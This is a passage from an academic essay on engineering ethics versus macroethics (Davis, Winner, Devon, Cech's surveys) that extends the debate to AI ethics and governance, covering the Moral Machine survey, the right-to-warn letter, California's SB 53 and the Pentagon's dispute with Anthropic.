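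In Davis's view, engineers create much of their responsibility by accepting it. Faults in the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, killed three patients and seriously injured three others. The manufacturer investigated, and Davis argues that engineers in that position can and should take on that work before anyone knows who was to blame. This supports Winner more than Davis acknowledges, because if engineers can accept a duty to investigate accidents that may not be their fault, they can also accept a duty to involve the public before a project begins.

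Davis answers the Winner passage in *Engineers and Sustainability*, arguing that the division into microethics and macroethics leaves out a level between them. He calls this level meso-ethics, meaning the special standards that members of a voluntary group, such as a club or a profession, accept for themselves. People who take jobs as engineers implicitly promise to work as engineers are supposed to, so the profession's code morally binds them but no one else. Davis would reserve the term macroethics for decisions that belong to citizens and governments.

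Davis illustrates this with an engineer helping to design an office printer with expected sales of about 10,000. The specification leaves open whether the machine should print on one side of the paper or both by default. If the engineer recommends two-sided printing and the company agrees, tens of thousands of people may use less paper without any change in the law. Davis considers this an ordinary question of professional ethics with a large social effect, and he thinks a course can include it without any new theory.

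Davis's harder example is a kitchen wastebasket that opens by itself. The sales department wants one, but it would need batteries, which pollute when they are made and when they are thrown away. If the company rejects the engineers' objections, Davis says, the engineers can ask a professional society to set a standard against such products, or ask the Environmental Protection Agency or Congress for rules. He already teaches students to finish every case by asking what they could do to make the same decision less likely to arise again, including working for new legislation.

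Herkert told Davis that this was close to his own position, except that engineers need not wait for a dispute over a design. Davis agreed, and concluded that they differed mainly about theory. That difference still affects what students discuss, because Davis leaves it to other subjects, such as political philosophy, to ask what society as a whole should do. But engineers who ask Congress to restrict battery-powered wastebaskets need to explain why people who want one should not be able to buy it. They can hardly prepare that argument in a course that examines only the engineer's role in making the argument.

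Davis's reply to the sentence about engaging others is also weak. He says that many codes already impose something like Winner's obligation, and cites the mechanical engineers' code, which requires members to "extend public knowledge" and prevent misunderstandings of engineering's achievements. An engineer could satisfy that rule by giving a lecture. Winner's version would also require engineers to listen to the public, who might understand an achievement and still not want it.

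Davis suspects that the critics' backgrounds explain some of the quarrel. Many came from the philosophy of technology or from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology. Those fields have always focused more on social policy than on individual decisions. In *Davis Discussant Remarks* (2010), he said the great weakness of STS was its inability to understand engineering as a distinct activity. The critics' backgrounds may explain why they noticed what they did, but do not show that they were wrong.

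### When ethics looks like taking sides

Some engineers thought ethicists were already too political. In December 1996 the magazine IEEE Spectrum published a discussion among experts on engineering ethics, two of whom indicated that they personally opposed some engineering work, including chemical weapons and a jail in Cook County. Several engineers wrote in to defend such work, and their letters included the complaint that the two had "confused a political stance with ethics".

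In *Towards a Social Ethics of Technology*, Devon takes the complaint seriously. He points out that the letter writers had their own ethical reasons for doing the work and felt that the experts had condemned them. He had seen the same thing happen in American Engineers for Social Responsibility, a small, short-lived group he belonged to. The group presented one set of values as if they were values in general, and some engineers with different values said it excluded them.

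Devon's solution, which he calls social ethics, is to study how people make decisions about technology and leave individuals to choose which causes to support. A class on a weapons programme would examine who decided to build it, what they knew, whose interests they heard, and how they dealt with disagreement. Devon does commit to two values. People should understand a technology's consequences as fully as they can, and the right people should take part in the decision. He adds that working out who the right people are should be a major part of the subject.

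This is a good way to run a class that includes both a pacifist and a weapons designer, but it is less neutral than it appears, as one of Devon's examples shows. He says that opponents of abortion take a position on whether it is wrong, while supporters of abortion rights take a position on who should decide. But someone who believes that abortion takes a life will not accept that the second question can be settled separately from the first. Similarly, whether a military command, a company or a town makes the decision about a chemical weapon or a nuclear plant can largely determine the result. Students therefore have to argue about the procedure too, and Devon's approach works best when the teacher admits that this argument is partly political.

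### What students learn

Surveys of teachers give Davis some support. *Macroethics Education in Engineering and Computing Courses* reports more than 1,100 faculty responses. Over half of the respondents said they taught professional practice and the effects of technology on society in at least one course, and only 12% covered no social or ethical topics. But 67% thought undergraduates learned too little about these issues, and 80% thought graduate students did. Teachers who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer, which would make both the coverage and the dissatisfaction look greater than they are.

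A survey of practising engineers is less encouraging. According to ASEE Prism's *Training Watchdog Engineers* (2021), fewer than a quarter of the employed engineers who responded had received training on their responsibilities to public welfare during their degrees. Only 28% had received training on the policy implications of engineering design from an employer or professional society. These figures need not contradict the faculty survey, because many of the engineers graduated years ago and a topic taught in one course will not reach every student.

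Researchers have also studied the teaching and its results more closely. Colby and Sullivan (2008), in *Ethics Teaching in Undergraduate Engineering Education*, visited mechanical and electrical engineering programmes at seven American institutions. They proposed using the profession's codes of ethics to define what students should learn, which is closer to Davis's approach than to Winner's. *Engineering Ethics as an Expert-Guided and Socially-Situated Activity* (2020) draws on observations of university research groups. The students rarely, if ever, discussed the ethical or social implications of their work during routine activities, which would have worried Winner, because this is when nothing has gone wrong and a project can still change. The conversations became broader and deeper when an engineering expert guided them.

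In *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), the sociologist Erin Cech reports on 245 people who entered engineering programmes at four American institutions in 2003 and answered web surveys each year for four years. They rated how important various things were to a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 in the first year to 3.94 in the third. The average for professional and ethical responsibilities fell much less, from 4.31 to 4.19. Students can therefore go on valuing ethical conduct while losing interest in what technology does to society, which is close to what Winner feared.

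Cech also asked students to rate how important different topics were in their programmes, on a scale from 1 to 4. In the first year, foundations in mathematics and science averaged 3.73 and the policy implications of engineering averaged 2.91. By the third year, the policy rating had fallen to 2.68. She concludes that the programmes' weak emphasis on ethical and social engagement caused part of the decline in students' concern for the public. The two are connected in her data, but the direction is less certain, because students who have lost interest may also notice less of what their teachers say about policy. She surveyed only engineering students, so she could not compare them with students in other subjects, who may have changed in the same way.

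Cech's later article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), extends the study beyond graduation. EdTech Magazine (2013) reports that she surveyed the participants again 18 months after they graduated. Among those who took engineering jobs, interest in public welfare did not return. Students had learned the profession's code of ethics, but this evidently did not prevent the decline. Cech attributes the decline to a culture in which engineers treat nontechnical matters as irrelevant to solving a problem. If she is right, one macroethics course would have to counter what students absorb from the rest of the degree.

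Cech sees some hope in the link between what programmes emphasise and what students come to believe, since programmes could change their emphasis. But she measured beliefs, and Winner's standard was involvement in public life. None of these studies shows that macroethical teaching changes what graduates do. To find out, researchers would need to compare engineers who had taken such courses with similar engineers who had not, and follow both groups long enough to see who joined a standards committee, spoke at a public hearing or questioned the purpose of a project while it could still be changed.

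## AI ethics and AI governance: does the argument carry over?

Critics of AI ethics have made a complaint much like Winner's. They say AI ethics covers how developers and firms should behave while they build a system, but leaves open who decides whether they should build it. AI ethics here means the principles, codes and training meant to guide the people and firms that build AI. AI governance means the laws, institutions and agreements by which societies decide what AI anyone may build and use, and who makes that decision.

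Winner was criticising university courses, whereas technology companies wrote or paid for much of AI ethics. Critics of AI ethics therefore also accuse companies of using ethics to hold off regulation, a charge Winner did not make against teachers of engineering ethics.

### The complaint about AI ethics

*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) analysed seven public statements on ethical AI published since December 2015. Their sources included OpenAI, human rights groups, the police-equipment maker Axon, and the Partnership on AI, whose founding members were large technology companies. The statements treated the arrival of AI as inevitable and examined design decisions far more closely than business decisions, which left "better building" as the only ethical course. Human rights groups came closest to offering another in the Toronto Declaration, where they said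 companies should consider not deploying a system if the risk to people's rights was too high.

Axon's ethics board had no power to veto the company's plans. Winner described this kind of role in his 1992 article. In a passage that The Frailest Thing quotes, he warned that philosophers would join a project late, as "values experts", and imagined someone on the project asking, "What are the results from the ethics lab?"

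Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and they can lose their licence for misconduct. AI developers have no such common aim, and they can keep working after being expelled from a professional society. Mittelstadt argued that codes of AI ethics direct attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical organisations and business models. He wanted an ethics of organisations and suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. These proposals only partly address Winner's critique, because a licensed developer in a well-run company could still build something that the public had never discussed.

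Ben Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, comes closest to Winner's view. He says that debates in technology ethics are about how to build things better and rarely about whether to build them, let alone who should decide. One of his examples is the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had 52 members, four of them ethicists. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was assigned to draft "red lines" that no use of AI should cross, but industry representatives had them removed.

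Mittelstadt and Green both rely on Greene and colleagues, who studied only seven documents, so the three papers are not independent evidence. Green also reports that scholars disagree about what the label covers. Some count activists who resist harmful technology as part of the ethics movement, and on that definition the complaint is much less accurate. The complaint fairly describes what companies and their partners published in the late 2010s.

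All three reach a conclusion similar to that of Winner's 1990 essay, but none seems to have taken the argument from it. Greene and colleagues cite "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), Green cites *The Whale and the Reactor*, and Mittelstadt does not discuss Winner. Other writers on AI also use Winner's account of artifacts. An article in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), the special issue that Green introduced, answers data scientists who say "I am just an engineer" with Winner's comparison between innovations and acts of legislation. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) uses the 1980 essay to argue that aligning AI with human values is a political project.

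More recent work puts the complaint in terms of power. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes asking who decides, when, on what evidence, and what recourse other people have. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) argues that an ethics structure should be judged more by its influence on what a company develops than by its visibility. A company could meet that standard and still do poorly on the first paper's questions, because an ethics team can stop a harmful product without the public having any part in the decision.

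Winner seems to have published little about AI. His preface to the 2020 edition of *The Whale and the Reactor* mentions it once, in a list of debates where people now discuss political artifacts. The preface also says that technological innovation and political oligarchy have become "fraternal twins", but this is about technology in general. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary refers to Winner's "extended retreat from published debates". Zachary draws instead on an essay from about 25 years earlier, in which Winner observed that most people think they must scramble to catch up with technology whose course nobody can deliberate about. Zachary finds the same belief in speeches about AI by Senator Bernie Sanders and former President Joe Biden. Scholars are also applying Winner's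 ideas to AI. One example is *On Bullshit Engines' Politics* (Williams, 2026), a chapter for a book on Winner's legacy.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online survey about what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Awad and colleagues published the results in Nature in 2018 as *The Moral Machine experiment*. In each session a visitor saw 13 crashes and chose between two outcomes for each. A car with failed brakes might carry on and kill two elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill a younger passenger. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and estimated how much each factor affected people's choices.

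"The Moral Machine experiment" collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included many in Asia. It also conflicted with the 2017 advice of a German government commission, which rejected any choice between victims based on personal features such as age. The respondents were volunteers, and a disproportionate number were young, educated men, so the totals do not represent world opinion.

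In one respect the survey did what Winner asked for, because it took a question out of the laboratory and put it to millions of people. Awad and colleagues wanted the public to tell carmakers and regulators its preferences before the cars made such choices. But the researchers had already decided what the question was. Respondents could not answer that the street should have had a lower speed limit or a barrier, that the manufacturer should pay for the deaths, or that the city should not have allowed the cars. Awad and colleagues did consider that people might reject driverless cars, but they treated this mainly as a danger, since citizens who disliked the ethical rules might give up the benefits expected from the cars.

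Philosophers had objected to this kind of case before the results came out. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, pointed out that such dilemmas set aside moral and legal responsibility. The dilemmas also show one person choosing in an instant between outcomes that are known for certain, whereas many people plan a car's behaviour in advance and can only estimate the risks. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argued that the dilemmas seem to demand a moral answer when the problem needs a political one. He recommended studying ordinary situations, such as a car approaching a crossing with poor visibility. A small change in how cautiously cars drive in such situations could affect far more people than a rule for rare crashes.

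*Beyond Personhood* also points out that when designers combine many people's personal preferences and build a system to satisfy them, they turn those preferences into a rule for everyone, which may not be what people would want as a group. In the survey, someone might instinctively save the child in the picture but still oppose a law that gave old people less protection on the road. People can discover that difference by discussing the rule with others, but the survey gave them no chance to.

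The survey is still useful on the narrow question it covered. It showed that preferences differ between countries and that some popular preferences conflict with official advice, which a regulator would want to know, but it does not show what people think about driverless cars.

### Insiders' warnings

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their situation resembled the textbook whistleblower's dilemma. They believed AI could cause serious harm, but confidentiality agreements restricted what they could say about their employers. Weeks earlier, journalists had reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would drop the practice.

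The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments. Companies would not enforce agreements that banned criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would support open criticism by staff, as long as it protected trade secrets. They would not punish employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. The signatories said ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it mainly covers illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

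California put part of this into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

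The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It applies when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not when they go to the press. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These provisions would not protect an engineer for saying that a safe and lawful product would do lasting harm to working life.

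The attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports is due in 2027, so the state has not yet published figures on how people are using the new protection. The act also faces political opposition. Technology and Society reported in May 2026 that President Donald Trump was attempting to remove state AI laws already in force.

SB 53 complicates the contrast between ethics and governance, because whistleblower law is a form of governance. Legislators decided that employees should not have to choose between protecting their careers and giving a warning, and they changed the rules for everyone in that position. Davis similarly advises students to finish each case by asking how to make the dilemma less likely to recur.

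Governments also need insiders. SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but officials may struggle to tell whether a company has left something out unless an insider tells them. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, goes further, arguing that governance alone cannot ensure responsible AI because states often have reasons to rely on powerful companies instead of constraining them. Reis therefore looks to AI workers to bring about change.

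This is a good argument for keeping individual conscience in the account, and Winner never wanted to remove it. But workers cannot be solely responsible. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry and found that they still had limited training and uneven support from their organisations. An insider's warning can also reach officials without reaching the public. SB 53 makes it easier to tell the government about a danger, but it does not require anyone to ask citizens what they want built.

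### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This case runs against what the critics of AI ethics mostly assume, which is that companies want fewer limits and public authority would impose more.

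The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Winner's theory of artifacts helps explain why this mattered so much to both sides. A company that can change how a model behaves keeps some power over the people who use it, so the dispute about a product's design was also about who controls the armed forces' tools.

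The democratic argument for the government's position is that voters elect the president and Congress, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a supplier could decide which military operations were acceptable, it would hold the kind of private power over public life that Winner criticised. But a company can decline to sell something without claiming to govern, much as the signatories of the Star Wars pledge declined research money. The dispute is harder to settle because the government did more than find another supplier; it also gave the company a damaging designation.

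The case therefore counts against any simple rule that decisions improve when they move from companies to the state. It also shows that a company's ethical limits can matter, since the government would probably not have fought limits that had no effect. But if the armed forces can get a similar model elsewhere, one supplier's refusal will not decide whether they use AI for surveillance or weapons.

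### What one firm's restraint achieves

Green describes an earlier case in which Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees objected. Several years later the company was aggressively pursuing new defence contracts. The employees changed what Google did for a time, but they did not establish a rule that would hold once the company no longer wanted to follow it.

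Restraint can also cost a company money. Green reports that share prices at Facebook and Twitter fell rapidly after they tried to improve privacy and curb disinformation. Share prices move for many reasons, but executives who expect such a fall have a motive to avoid similar efforts. A company that limits itself may also lose business to competitors that do not. Green credits the most notable improvements in the use and regulation of technology to activists, workers, journalists and scholars acting together.

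AI provides a better argument for macroethics than most of the classroom cases, because even the head of a leading company cannot set the industry's direction alone. An agreement or law that applied to every developer could have a much larger effect.

### Government decisions and public deliberation

A defender of Winner can reply that the Pentagon case involves a government decision, which is different from democratic deliberation. In 1992, Winner asked how citizens can and should take part in decisions about technology. Officials who negotiate a contract with a supplier have public authority, but they need not consult the people the military might watch. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that engineers, corporations and policymakers should not settle the future of AI alone, and that the people most likely to suffer from it should have a prominent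 voice.

The reply risks being too convenient if it lets Winner's supporters dismiss every government decision they dislike as insufficiently democratic. The four questions from *The urban right to AI* provide a fairer test. In the Pentagon case, the main decision-makers were officials and a company, and they argued about the limits when the military already wanted to use the product. Anthropic could go to court, but a person who feared surveillance had no obvious place in the negotiation. Both courts had to rule on the designation, not on whether the United States should want autonomous weapons. Congress could take up that question, and citizens could press it to do so.

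Winner has described what a better arrangement might look like. In his 2020 prize speech, *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (Winner, 2021), he recalled the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to study new technologies and advise legislators. At some meetings he attended, researchers sat at a rectangle of tables, and around them sat observers, often from businesses with a stake in the subject. The observers generally thought Congress should not interfere with companies' plans. Winner and others wanted the office to include ordinary citizens, but they made little progress, and a new Republican majority in Congress closed the office in 1995.

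He proposed reviving the office and adding a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts. Members, perhaps chosen at random, would do research and organise public debates about future technology. Schraube (2021), in *Langdon Winner’s Theory of Technological Politics*, likewise includes citizens' panels among the theory's requirements, and wants people to consider a technology's effects from the start of its design. A council could discuss the use of AI for military surveillance before the Pentagon signed a contract. Unlike respondents to the Moral Machine, its members could reject the choices that officials gave them.

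Such councils would have their own weaknesses. Random selection gives members no authority to overrule an elected government, so Congress would still have to act on what they said. Much military information is secret, and companies release new models faster than 435 councils could study them. Members might also favour uses of AI that Winner would oppose. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, to the whole process of developing and using AI. It also acknowledges that democratic control raises questions about institutions that no method of collecting feedback can answer. Someone must still choose the agenda and decide who may vote, and a government must agree to be bound by the result. In a July 2021 postscript, Winner wrote that his hopes for joining democratic deliberation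 with the shaping of technology seemed "more remote than ever".
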